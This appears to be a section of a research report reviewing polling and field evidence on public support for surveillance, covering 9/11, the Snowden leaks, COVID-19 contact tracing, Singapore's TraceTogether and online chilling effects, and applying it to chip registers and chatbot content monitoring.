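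Court approval and a narrow target are the design features with the best evidence, and each adds roughly 10 points of support. Good data security may add as much, mostly by preventing a loss of support. The figures come from different countries, years and question formats, so their ranking is uncertain. In *Public Opinion on Government Surveillance of Smartphones*, Albert proposed a German experiment that might have clarified the ranking. It would vary the type of data, the number of people affected, mandatory court orders and the use of AI in a single survey of 1,000 people in January 2025. His abstract predates the fieldwork and has no results.

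### What a choice between invented policies leaves out

A policy feature can do well in a conjoint experiment even if most respondents oppose it. Suppose 40 percent of respondents always choose an international chip registry over a national one. The other 60 percent prefer a national registry but care more about how long it keeps records, so they choose the policy with the shorter storage time and consider who runs the registry only when the storage times are equal. Suppose also that when two policies differ in who runs the registry, the storage times are equal in half the cases and the international registry has the shorter time in a quarter. The 60 percent then choose the international registry in that quarter of cases, which brings its share of all respondents' choices to 55 percent.

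If 40 percent of respondents always chose the international registry and the other 60 percent chose it a quarter of the time, respondents overall would choose it 55 percent of the time (40 + 0.25 × 60), and researchers would correctly report a positive effect. Yet a referendum on that feature alone would go 60 to 40 against it. The average effect combines which side people are on with how strongly they feel. The 2.9-point effect for international rules in the seven-country experiment could therefore come from a majority with a mild preference or a minority with a strong one.

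Experiments on hypothetical policies may also understate how many people would tolerate monitoring once it was in place. In the 2013 experiment, even the most favorable description of the phone and email program got only 41 percent support. In another Pew survey at about the same time, 50 percent approved of the government's actual program and 44 percent disapproved. Pew thinks one reason for the difference is that respondents in the experiment were judging something the government might do, while those in the other survey were judging something it was already doing. People may give an existing program the benefit of the doubt or assume there was a reason for it. Legislators would still have to pass a monitoring policy before they could benefit from this effect.

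Most of the policies in these experiments also have no named sponsor. In an experiment on surveillance after terrorist attacks, respondents' sympathy for the party behind the proposal affected their support, while the terrorists' ideology made little difference. A real AI bill is associated with a president, a party and usually some companies, and many voters will consider those before they consider whether the bill requires a warrant.

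Researchers at the University of Texas designed an experiment to test how different arguments about AI surveillance affect support for regulating it. Participants would read one of seven short paragraphs, or none, and then say whether they supported new regulation and would take political action. One paragraph warned of mission creep, in which authorities introduce surveillance for an emergency and keep using it afterward. The others covered safer cities, Chinese suppliers, human rights, spying on dissidents and journalists, errors and racial bias, and the risk that regulation would stifle innovation. The researchers planned to begin with undergraduates and then survey national samples in the United States and the United Kingdom, but their poster presents only the design.

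Even in that experiment, each respondent would read only one paragraph, one time. In a dispute over a monitoring bill, the companies it covers can repeat their argument for months and take it directly to legislators, as Nvidia did in 2025. Most voters would never compare the bill with an alternative.

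## How emergencies change support for surveillance

A crisis may raise support for surveillance more than careful design can. In the four-country European experiments, a reminder of recent terrorist attacks raised support by at least as much as limiting the measures to potential criminals. Polls from around the September 2001 attacks, the intelligence leaks of 2013 and the COVID-19 pandemic can help assess whether one serious AI disaster would quickly make chip registers, and perhaps even content monitoring, acceptable. None of these polls concerns AI, and nearly all of them measure stated support.

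### After the attacks of September 2001

In *Negative Liberty*, the political scientist Darren Davis tracked American opinion for three years after the 9/11 attacks and found that people were at first willing to let the government roll back some liberties. Davis also cites a 1996 poll in which 32 percent thought the average person would have to give up civil liberties. Pew Research Center's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009) and Heimlich's *Ten Years After 9/11* (2011) report later answers to much the same question. Other pollsters asked whether it was more important for the government to investigate possible terrorist threats, even at the expense of personal privacy, or to stay out of people's privacy. The table shows both series, with a dash where there is no figure.

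| Date | Giving up some civil liberties will be necessary | Investigating threats matters more than privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 32% | – |
| Weeks after the 2001 attacks | 55% | – |
| June 2002 | – | 79% |
| September 2003 | – | 73% |
| January 2006 | – | 65% |
| January 2007 | 40% | – |
| Mid-2009 | 27% | – |
| January 2010 | – | 75% |
| August 2011 | 40% | – |
| June 2013 | – | 62% |

On the civil liberties question, the effect of the attacks had disappeared by 2009. The share was then slightly below its 1996 level, and even 1996 was not an especially calm year, because the Oklahoma City bombing was still recent. The rise to 40 percent in 2011 is harder to explain, but Pew did its interviews just before the tenth anniversary of the attacks, and the renewed news coverage may have contributed.

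Support for investigating threats fell more slowly and never dropped below 60 percent. The question was about the FBI until 2003 and about the federal government afterward, so the change in wording may explain part of the early decline. Support was 75 percent in January 2010, three weeks after a man tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit, and 68 percent by November.

The two series differ so much partly because "giving up civil liberties" sounds like a loss to the respondent, while "investigating threats" sounds like something that happens to other people. Davis doubts that people react to the general term as they do to particular liberties. Pew's question also asks what will be necessary, which is different from what respondents are willing to accept. *One in Four Would Trade Rights for Security* (Spak, 2011) reports a USA Today/Gallup poll that asked more directly about trading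 away basic liberties. It found 47 percent in favor in January 2002 and only about 25 percent in 2011, within weeks of the Pew poll that found 40 percent.

The claim that the public "accepted surveillance after 9/11" could therefore refer to a majority that lasted a few months or one that lasted more than a decade, depending on the question asked. For AI, asking people whether they would let a company scan their own conversations resembles the question that produced the shorter majority, while asking whether the government should investigate dangerous users resembles the one that produced the longer majority.

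### Threat and trust together

Fear alone did not decide who was willing to give up liberties. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, analyzed a national survey from the winter after the attacks. People who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but the size of this effect depended on how much they trusted the government. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a model of it looks like this:

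willingness = *a* + *b* × threat + *c* × trust + *d* × (threat × trust)

In this model, one more unit of threat raises willingness by *b* + *d* × trust. If *d* is positive, fear has a larger effect on people who trust the government. Suppose that threat and trust are each either low (0) or high (1), and that *a* is 30, *b* is 5, and *c* and *d* are both 15. These numbers are invented, but they give a pattern like the one Davis and Silver describe:

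| Share willing to give up some liberties | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust in government | 30% | 35% |
| High trust in government | 45% | 65% |

Here, fear raises support for surveillance by 20 points among people who trust the government, but by only 5 among people who don't. This matches Davis and Silver's finding that people with less trust in the government are less willing to trade civil liberties for security, however threatened they feel.

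In the model, support can also fall while people feel just as threatened. According to a review of Davis's book published by the Independent Institute, a libertarian research group, the share of Americans who trusted their political authorities rose above 60 percent immediately after the attacks and was back to about 30 percent by late 2004. If everyone in the invented example feels highly threatened throughout and 60 percent trust the government, 53 percent of the population would be willing to give up liberties (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 35). If only 30 percent trust it, that share would be 44 percent, 9 points lower.

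A third characteristic could explain some of this pattern, as with other correlations between trust and acceptance. But if the interaction is real, a government that mishandles an emergency loses support for surveillance when people are most afraid.

This is a problem for AI because most Americans already doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately. The 2001 attacks raised trust in government as well as fear, as attacks from abroad often do. An accident at an American AI company might not raise trust, particularly if officials had known about the company's problems and done nothing.

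### How the parties traded places on the NSA

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, had taken from the agency. The documents showed that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) reports a telephone poll of 1,004 adults conducted June 6–9, in the first days of the story. Fifty-six percent found the phone program acceptable and 41 percent did not.

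That was close to the result in January 2006, when 51 percent accepted an earlier NSA program under President Bush. Views within each party had changed more than the overall figures show. In both 2002 and 2013, Pew also asked, in identical words, whether the government should be able to monitor everyone's email and other online activity if officials say this might prevent attacks. The table includes those answers.

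| | NSA program acceptable, 2006 | NSA program acceptable, 2013 | Should monitor everyone's email, 2002 | Should monitor everyone's email, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 75% | 52% | 53% | 45% |
| Democrats | 37% | 64% | 41% | 53% |
| Independents | 44% | 53% | 45% | 38% |
| Everyone | 51% | 56% | 45% | 45% |

Between 2006 and 2013, Republicans went from being 38 points more accepting of the NSA programs than Democrats to being 12 points less accepting. Changes in the poll questions may explain some of this shift. In 2006, pollsters described agents listening in on suspects without court approval. In 2013, they described secret court orders to track the calls of millions of people. A Democrat who cared about court approval and a Republican who cared about targeting suspects could therefore have given different answers in 2013 even if their views were the same.

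The email question avoids this problem, and the swing on it was 20 points. Pew asked only 165 Republicans and 238 Democrats that question in 2013. If the 2002 groups were about as small, the margin of error on the swing is roughly 17 points, so the reversal is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

The most obvious change was the president. Bush held office in 2002 and 2006 and Obama in 2013, and each party's supporters became more comfortable with surveillance when their own party held the presidency. This fits Davis and Silver's finding on trust, but it also fits the explanation that people repeat what their party's leaders say, and the polls can't distinguish between the two. Willingness to give up liberties also fell especially sharply among Republicans between 2007 and 2009, when Obama took office.

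In May 2006, most Democrats supported news reports about secret anti-terrorism programs, while most Republicans thought the press should not publish them. By July 2013, views of such leaks had also changed in both parties, according to a poll by Pew Research Center (2013).

Independents' opinions are the most useful for judging support for the surveillance itself, since they belonged to neither president's party. The share of independents who opposed monitoring everyone's email rose from 49 to 60 percent, but total opposition rose by only 5 points because Democrats became less opposed. Support for a monitoring program can therefore fall among independents while barely changing overall.

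These polls do not rule out that the leaks had an effect. Pew finished the first one within days after the story broke, when only 27 percent of people were following the news about phone records very closely. Those who found the program unacceptable were following the news more closely than those who accepted it. In a poll the next week, Pew Research Center (2013) asked about the collection of phone and internet data together, and 48 percent approved while 47 percent disapproved. Fifty-three percent believed that the program had helped prevent attacks, so a good part of the support rested on a claim that the public could not check.

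Support for rules on AI compute would be vulnerable to the same reversals, since both parties can expect to lose the presidency at some point. A party's voters might be satisfied with a law that lets officials see who rents large amounts of compute, then be alarmed by the same law two years later. Chip tracking may be less vulnerable than most measures because its stated targets are foreign buyers and because majorities of both parties' voters supported the Chip Security Act.

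### The pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could study a danger that varied from week to week and from place to place, which terrorism seldom allows. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. One survey covered about 1,000 people a week in each of 13 countries from the end of March 2020 to January 2021. A more detailed survey covered 13,352 people in seven countries in the spring of 2020.

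At the start, 77 percent of respondents across all countries were willing to sacrifice some of their own rights during the crisis. The share was about 61 percent in the United States, 83 percent in China and 42 percent in Japan. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I am willing to relax privacy protections", which went on to mention a benefit (better government decisions) but no drawback. This wording probably inflated the percentages, so changes over time and comparisons between groups are more reliable than the levels themselves.

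People who worried more about the disease were more willing to give up rights. This doesn't prove that worry was the cause, because a cautious person may both worry more and like strict rules. So Alsan and colleagues looked for changes in worry that had outside causes. In the weekly survey, they used changes in local COVID-19 deaths. In the in-depth survey, they showed half the respondents outside China screens explaining how the disease spreads exponentially and overwhelms hospitals.

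Both methods gave similar results. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in worry, which is roughly the difference between an average person and someone more worried than five people in six.

| Source of the extra worry | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Local deaths | Willing to sacrifice own rights | +10.5 points |
| Local deaths | Willing to relax privacy protections | +12.9 points |
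| Information screens | Willing to sacrifice own rights | +16 points |
| Information screens | Willing to download a tracing app | +22.2 points |

In the in-depth survey, respondents who had not seen the screens would support tracking infected people's phones only if it saved at least 49 of every 100 people who would otherwise have died. For tracking everyone, the threshold was 55. Extra worry lowered these thresholds by 11 and 14, respectively. Respondents thus required only slightly more benefit from tracking everyone than from tracking the infected, which suggests that targeting mattered less here than in the European terrorism experiments. This may be because infected people have done nothing wrong and almost anyone could become infected.

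The poorest quarter of respondents were 14 points less willing to give up their rights than the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. In South Korea, people who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were also less willing. A plausible reason is that these groups expect the government to watch them in particular. Respondents whose own party was in power were 4 points more willing, a smaller effect than the one seen in American opinion on the NSA.

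Willingness fell quickly, by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation between the end of March and mid-June 2020. Starting from 77 percent, that would be a drop of about 8 points in eleven weeks. Cases and worry had also fallen, so the drop alone could mean that people were responding sensibly to a smaller danger.

German data suggest that factors besides perceived risk also affected support. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* reports four survey waves during 2020. Germans' perceived risk followed infections, rising in spring, falling in summer and rising again in November. Their acceptance of privacy-invading measures, such as temporarily suspending data protection rules, tended to decline over the year despite the renewed danger. This is compatible with Alsan and colleagues' finding that more worried people were more willing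 in any given week, because everyone's willingness can decline over time as people tire of the measures or see how they work in practice.

Support did not keep pace with the death toll as it rose, either. In *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic*, Lewandowsky, Dennis and colleagues (2021) analyzed answers from 1,810 people surveyed in the United Kingdom on March 28–29, 2020, and 1,446 surveyed on April 16. Between the two dates, British deaths rose from 1,161 to 14,915, but the public's sense of risk barely changed, perhaps because people already understood how serious the disease was.

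Each British respondent read about one tracking scheme. About 70 percent accepted a voluntary app, whether it stored data on a government server or used anonymous Bluetooth signals between phones. More than 60 percent accepted a compulsory scheme in which the government could track every mobile phone and use the data to fine or arrest people who broke the lockdown. In normal times, such a scheme would seem authoritarian. Trust in the government to protect people's privacy and use the data properly was the best predictor of acceptance, far better than how dangerous respondents thought the virus was.

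Americans were less supportive. *Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Zhang, Kreps and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of about 2,000 adults on June 24–25, 2020. Sixty-two percent supported compulsory temperature checks in public places, 57 percent supported more contact tracing by health workers, and 42 percent supported the government encouraging people to use a tracing app. The least popular of the nine measures was letting health workers look at infected people's card payments. Compulsory temperature checks may have been more popular than a voluntary app because they do not record where people have been.

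Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reminding people of the emergency would raise support. A random half of the sample answered questions about their own experience of COVID-19 before judging the app, and the other half answered them afterward. The order made no detectable difference, probably because the pandemic was already on people's minds in June 2020. People who had been ill, or knew someone who had, supported surveillance more, so experiencing harm may affect support in a way that a survey prompt cannot. All these figures come from hypothetical questions. *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia* found that far fewer people downloaded the government's app than had endorsed it.

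### Expiry dates and renewals

Because support for surveillance may fade, a legislature can promise to make the surveillance temporary. It can do this with a sunset clause, which ends a power or requires the deletion of data on a set date unless lawmakers act. Studies have found conflicting results on whether sunset clauses increase public support.

Lewandowsky and colleagues asked respondents in Britain who had rejected a scheme whether they would accept it if the government deleted the data after six months. Acceptance rose for every scheme. Letting people opt out of the compulsory scheme raised its acceptance to nearly 90 percent. But the researchers made these offers only to people who had just refused, so acceptance could not fall, and some respondents may have said yes because the new version looked like a concession.

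In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues described a single app to each person and randomly varied six of its features, including whether it would expire when health authorities declared the pandemic over, when a vaccine arrived, or at no stated time. The expiry condition had no statistically significant effect. The only feature that did was storing data on users' phones instead of a central server, which raised the reported likelihood of downloading the app by 5.4 points. With about 1,900 smartphone owners, the test could have missed a gain of two or three points from an expiry date. The British promise to delete data in six months was also more concrete than the American one, which depended on an official declaring the danger over.

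Respondents who were indifferent to expiry dates had some historical reason to be. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, the main law it passed after the 2001 attacks, to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, it made 14 of them permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two, which it then extended several times. The law's requirement that banks identify their customers had no automatic expiry date. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after the Snowden leaks, and the last temporary powers lapsed in March 2020 when it failed to agree on another extension.

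Americans' willingness to give up civil liberties fell by half in eight years, while most of the expiring powers became permanent within five. But other measures showed continued support. In January 2006, two months before Congress made most of those powers permanent, 65 percent of Americans still put investigating threats ahead of privacy. Pew Research Center found in 2010 that 47 percent worried more that anti-terrorism policies had not gone far enough, and 32 percent that they had gone too far. *Wait and see?*, a paper on how attacks change opinion, cites research showing that a large share of Americans still backed the Bush-era measures many years later. Congress kept these powers while the public was divided or mildly in favor and few voters were paying attention.

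Darren Davis made a similar judgment in Civil Beat (2015) when the powers came up for renewal again. He thought a slight majority probably supported renewal, though polling was too patchy to be sure. He also thought support depended largely on who was under suspicion.

A sunset clause forces a vote that public opinion alone would not, and it puts the burden on those who want the power to continue. In 2020, a few powers ended this way even though no majority in Congress had voted to abolish them. An expiry date for a chip register would mean little unless the law also required deletion of the records, because a government could let the reporting duty lapse and keep the list.

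### TraceTogether

In Singapore, an assurance about surveillance failed even though no one expanded the surveillance. The TraceTogether app, and a small token for people without a suitable phone, recorded which other devices had been nearby. The encrypted records stayed on the device and were deleted after 25 days. From at least mid-2020, several ministers assured the public that the data would be used only to trace COVID-19 contacts, according to an opposition speech published by the Workers' Party (2021).

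On January 4, 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. Tan (2021) answered for the government, in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let them obtain any data for a criminal investigation. The next day Balakrishnan (2021), the minister responsible for the program, explained the earlier promise by saying, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC," in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*.

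Singapore's police could use contact-tracing data without a new law or policy change, because a power that predated the app covered whatever data existed. This use was lawful from the first day, whereas most warnings about function creep describe officials who gradually find new uses for a database. The public learned of the police's access only because somebody asked.

The government responded quickly once the news was out. MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a ministry statement of January 8, acknowledged the error and promised a law restricting police use to serious offenses. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill Wrap-Up Speech*, given during the February debate on the bill, Tan said that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, the same rank required to request bank records, and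 that the police's criminal investigation department would have to approve each request. The law therefore gave police less access than the code had, but more than the original promise allowed. Singapore wound the program down in early 2023, so in this case the surveillance did end.

There is little evidence on how much the episode reduced trust. In *TraceTogether and police investigations*, the opposition politician Giam feared that people would stop using the app. *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that the same police powers covered the national check-in system and a tracing device for migrant workers. *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes privacy as a significant barrier to acceptance of the program in Singapore,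 where people usually trust the government.

The app's design protected people better than the ministers' assurances did. Records stayed on the device, so police had to require a particular person to hand over a phone or token, and they could get at most 25 days of encounters. A central database of everyone's contacts would have exposed far more under the same legal code.

Records about AI use are in a similar position. A statute might say that a register of cloud customers exists only to enforce export controls, or a chatbot company might say that it keeps conversations only to detect abuse. Unless the law blocks other access, investigators with a general power to demand business records can demand these too. Drafters who want to limit the records to their stated purpose have to exempt them from that power before collection starts and require that unneeded records be deleted.

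### A risk that is mostly forecast

The attacks and the pandemic had visible victims. In Alsan and colleagues' model, a person gives up a liberty once the perceived risk exceeds a threshold that differs by person and by liberty. Local deaths raised the perceived risk above that threshold for many people. The most serious AI harms that monitoring is supposed to prevent have not happened, so there is no weekly death count to have the same effect. Most American voters think AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, but people can believe this without feeling the kind of fear they felt in March 2020. The share of voters who hold this belief hardly changed after the hacking incidents of 2026.

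Alsan and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that forecasts can increase support for restrictions. After reading what would happen if the disease spread unchecked, people became more worried and more willing to accept restrictions. But they could also see full hospitals on television. Someone who reads a similar explanation of how AI abilities might grow has only the explanation to go on, and can find experts who reject it.

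Terrorism also involved a foreign enemy. Advocates of chip tracking can point to one too, because tracking aims to keep processors from hostile governments. That argument is harder to make for content monitoring, which, like a tracing app, covers mostly innocent people. In the incidents of 2026, the agents also belonged to American companies, the same kind of company that would do the monitoring.

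During the pandemic, people could imagine a time when a vaccine had arrived, infections had fallen, and the tracking apps had no purpose. The campaign against terrorism had no foreseeable end, which is partly why Congress kept renewing the surveillance powers it had granted. Limits on AI training are more like the campaign against terrorism. Scher and colleagues expect that their proposed halt might last for decades, and a regulator who monitors large training runs would have more to monitor each year. A legislature could set an expiry date for such a scheme, but nobody could tell on that date whether the danger had passed.

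Public support for surveillance tends to rise after harm has occurred and weaken within months or a few years, but a working register of chips or a system of inspections takes years to build. A government that waits for the surge in support would probably still be building the system as support fell. Starting earlier means winning approval from a calm public that will ask about warrants, costs and who else gets the data.

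## How people behave when they think they are watched

People who tell pollsters they value privacy often give away their data for very little, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. If behavior is the better guide, polls overstate how strongly people would resist monitoring. But after the Snowden leaks of June 2013, traffic on sensitive subjects fell on Google and Wikipedia, which suggests that some people change their behavior when they learn they may be watched.

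### Bitcoin and pizza at MIT

In 2014, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave bitcoin to undergraduates who wanted to experiment with it. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that the researchers built into the sign-up. It had 3,108 participants (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). The researchers asked the students about their privacy preferences and then randomly varied what they saw.

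In one test, the project asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy.

Students also had to choose a digital wallet to hold the currency. The wallets differed in how much information they exposed to the public, to companies and to the government, and the website listed them in random order. The order affected which wallet students chose, often against their stated preferences. In a third test, some students read reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy protection, and they became less likely to avoid surveillance. Explaining the trade-offs in more detail did not bring students' choices closer to what they said they wanted.

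Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people seem unwilling to take "even very small actions" to preserve their privacy. The experiment randomly assigned what each student saw, so prior attitudes cannot explain the differences between the groups. But the students gave up their friends' addresses for the pizza, not their own secrets, and they had some reason to trust a project at their own university. Students may also have chosen the first wallet on the list because comparing wallets was tedious, in which case they would presumably have chosen the most private one if it had been at the top.

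Money also seems to matter more in practice than people expect. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) compared real requests for people's Amazon data with hypothetical ones. Higher payments led more people to share in both cases, but the effect was stronger when the request was real. Letting people see the data they would hand over also increased sharing. A survey about a hypothetical monitoring scheme may therefore misjudge the size of an effect even if it gets the direction right.

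### Resigned or indifferent

People may also give up data because they think they have already lost control of it. Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) tested this in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, a survey of about 1,500 American internet users. More than half agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. Turow and colleagues call these people resigned. Respondents who knew more about marketers' practices were, if anything, more willing to accept a discount in exchange for data, which suggests that people don't share data only because they misunderstand the consequences.

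*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes a field experiment on another rival explanation, uncertainty. People might disclose data because an immediate reward tempts them, or because they don't know how the disclosure will harm them later. People who expect to be tempted have a reason to commit in advance to a more private choice, while people who are uncertain have a reason to stay free to change their choice. The experiment therefore measured whether participants preferred commitment or flexibility. They made one decision during a survey and another later by email, with a Starbucks voucher as the reward.

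Indifferent users and resigned ones may both keep using a monitored service, so behavior alone can't distinguish them, but they may react very differently to a law. A resigned user has no reason to leave a chatbot that scans conversations if she assumes that every other chatbot does the same. She might still vote for a rule that requires a warrant, because a law could protect her on every chatbot. Continued use of a monitored service is therefore weak evidence that users approve of the monitoring.

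### Google searches after the Snowden leaks

The documents Snowden leaked included slides about PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) examined what people then typed into Google in the United States and ten of its trading partners, using weekly figures for 282 search terms during 2013. Some terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, some were personally embarrassing, and some were simply popular.

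Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one search term, partly on how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government. Marthews and Tucker compared the change in searches for sensitive terms after June 6 with the change for less sensitive terms, controlling for differences between terms, countries and weeks. Anything that reduced all searches equally, such as summer holidays, would therefore not affect the result.

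Searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user in trouble with the government fell by about 2 points on Google's index, where the average for all terms was 13. In the United States, they fell by 3.3 points. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend fell abroad but not detectably in the United States.

The index makes the size of the effect difficult to state. Google publishes each term's popularity on a relative scale of 0 to 100, not the number of searches. A fall of two points out of 13 would be about 15 percent, but Marthews and Tucker put the fall at roughly 10 percent, and a later study cites them for 5 percent. The findings also changed between drafts. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, described the first results as showing a small but definite change in the United States and none elsewhere. It called a claim that Americans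 had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis with the same week of June 2012 as a false starting date and found no change, so the season does not explain the fall. The Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, is harder to rule out. It could have raised searches about terrorism before the leaks, and their return to normal could then be mistaken for an effect of fear. However, one check covered only the five weeks before and after June 6, so it began more than two weeks after the bombing. In the United States, each extra point on the five-point trouble scale went with a fall of 2.0 index points in that period, close to the 2.2 for the whole year. This supports an effect of the leaks, though interest in the bombing may still have been fading in May.

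### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, followed monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. The average fell from 2.78 million views a month before the leaks to 2.25 million afterward, or about 19 percent. A simple average can mislead if traffic was already changing, so Penney also fitted this model:

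views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after June 2013 + *d* × months since June 2013

Here *b* is the trend before the leaks, *c* is the sudden change when they appeared, and *d* is the change in the trend afterward. For all 48 articles, the sudden drop was about 995,000 views, or more than 30 percent of the May total. But two wars in Gaza had greatly increased traffic to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was just under 25 percent, and the trend went from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a decline of 26,000.

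Penney then compared the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles that should not have worried anyone.

| Wikipedia articles | Sudden fall in June 2013 | Change in trend afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% | From rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related subjects | 19% | None detectable |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2% | None detectable |
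| All English Wikipedia | 15% | None detectable |

The size of the apparent effect depends on the comparison. Views of the terrorism articles fell 24 points more than views of those on infrastructure, 11 more than Wikipedia as a whole, and only 7 more than those on security agencies. Penney describes the 19 percent fall as statistically insignificant, but his table gives it a p-value of 0.010, meaning that a fall this large would be unlikely by chance. After correcting for similarity between neighboring months, he estimates that fall at 7 percent, compared with 25 percent for the terrorism articles.

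The Boston bombing is a bigger problem for this study than for the Google one. April and May 2013 were the last full months before the leaks, so if news of the attack raised views in those months, the model would overestimate how many views June would have had without the leaks. The data also don't show which country readers were in or whether they read the same information elsewhere.

Penney asked 415 online workers how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That is higher than their ratings for the risk of trouble with the government, but still below the midpoint. The traffic figures fit this moderate caution, since most reading continued. Curiosity could also outweigh caution, as in July 2014, a year after the leaks, when the Hamas article had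 1.2 million views, about 17 times its usual monthly number outside the two wars.

In *The Impact of Online Surveillance on Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) conclude from the Google, Wikipedia and other studies that mass digital surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect, even though openly watching one person signals more interest in that person. On balance, the evidence supports a real effect of uncertain size, perhaps a drop of a tenth in traffic on the most sensitive subjects. Traffic totals don't show whether many people became slightly more careful or a few stopped altogether. For a law on chatbots, the second outcome would be worse if those few had the most reason to fear the police.

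Penney thinks his results contradict the privacy paradox, because worried readers acted on their worries. But skipping an encyclopedia article usually takes little effort, while the MIT students had to give up a pizza or spend time comparing wallets to protect their privacy. The same person could easily avoid an article and still give up privacy for a pizza. Businesses, which rent most large amounts of compute, may weigh these tradeoffs differently. Marthews and Tucker cite a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 56 percent of members outside the United States said PRISM made them less likely to use an American cloud company. This figure measures intentions rather than canceled contracts.

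### Installing a contact-tracing app

During the pandemic, more people said they would cooperate than actually did. *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Altmann, Milsom and colleagues, 2020) surveyed about 6,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States early in the first wave. About three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install a tracing app.

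Actual use was much lower. *The Epidemiological Impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 28 percent of the population of England and Wales regularly used the app in late 2020. Germany's app had about 25 million downloads by early 2021, equal to roughly 30 percent of the country's population. France's first app had fewer than 3 million downloads in its first four and a half months, equal to about 4 percent of the population. The United States never had a national app.

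These percentages exaggerate the gap, because they include children and people without suitable phones, whom the survey did not cover. The apps also arrived months after the survey, when the first wave had passed and people could see technical faults that the survey's hypothetical app did not have. Even so, a gap this wide probably means many people who sincerely liked the idea never got around to installing the app.

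The MIT students disclosed more than their stated preferences implied, while these respondents cooperated less than they had promised. Both groups tended to do what took the least effort. Most users will therefore probably keep using a chatbot that scans conversations by default, whatever they say in polls, while a scheme that requires people to do something, such as upload an identity document, may lose people who support it in principle.

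### What people tell chatbots

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied what people disclosed in real conversations with a chatbot service that offered free access to OpenAI's models if users agreed to let researchers collect their chats. Personal identifiers appeared in 48 percent of the translation requests and 16 percent of the requests to edit code, often because users had pasted in whole emails or documents. Other users described sexual preferences or drug use in detail.

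These users knew that researchers would keep their conversations, and many disclosed sensitive things anyway. But people who minded this probably avoided the service, and there was no comparison group that believed its chats were private. So the transcripts can't show how much more the same people would have said without the notice.

Intimate subjects make up a small share of ordinary use but a very large number of messages. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI economists and outside researchers classified 1.9 percent of sampled messages as being about relationships or personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so at that rate about 340 million a week would be on these subjects. The researchers used software to sort the messages so that none of them had to read any, which is itself a form of automated content monitoring. Like the transcripts,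 these figures don't show what people hold back.

To test whether monitoring changes what people ask, researchers would have to tell a random half of users that staff may review flagged conversations, then compare what the two halves ask about. A sudden policy change could substitute for this experiment, as the leaks did in research on Google searches. In 2025, for example, a court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order lasted several months. OpenAI could compare how often users asked health or legal questions before and after the news, ideally using business customers whom the order did not cover as a comparison group. Without such a comparison, individual users' reports that they have stopped asking about their health are only anecdotal evidence.

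The same is true of people who say online that they have moved to a model on their own machine. Download counts for open models don't show how many people have moved for privacy, because they include downloads by companies, researchers and automated systems, and people also run local models to save money or to experiment.

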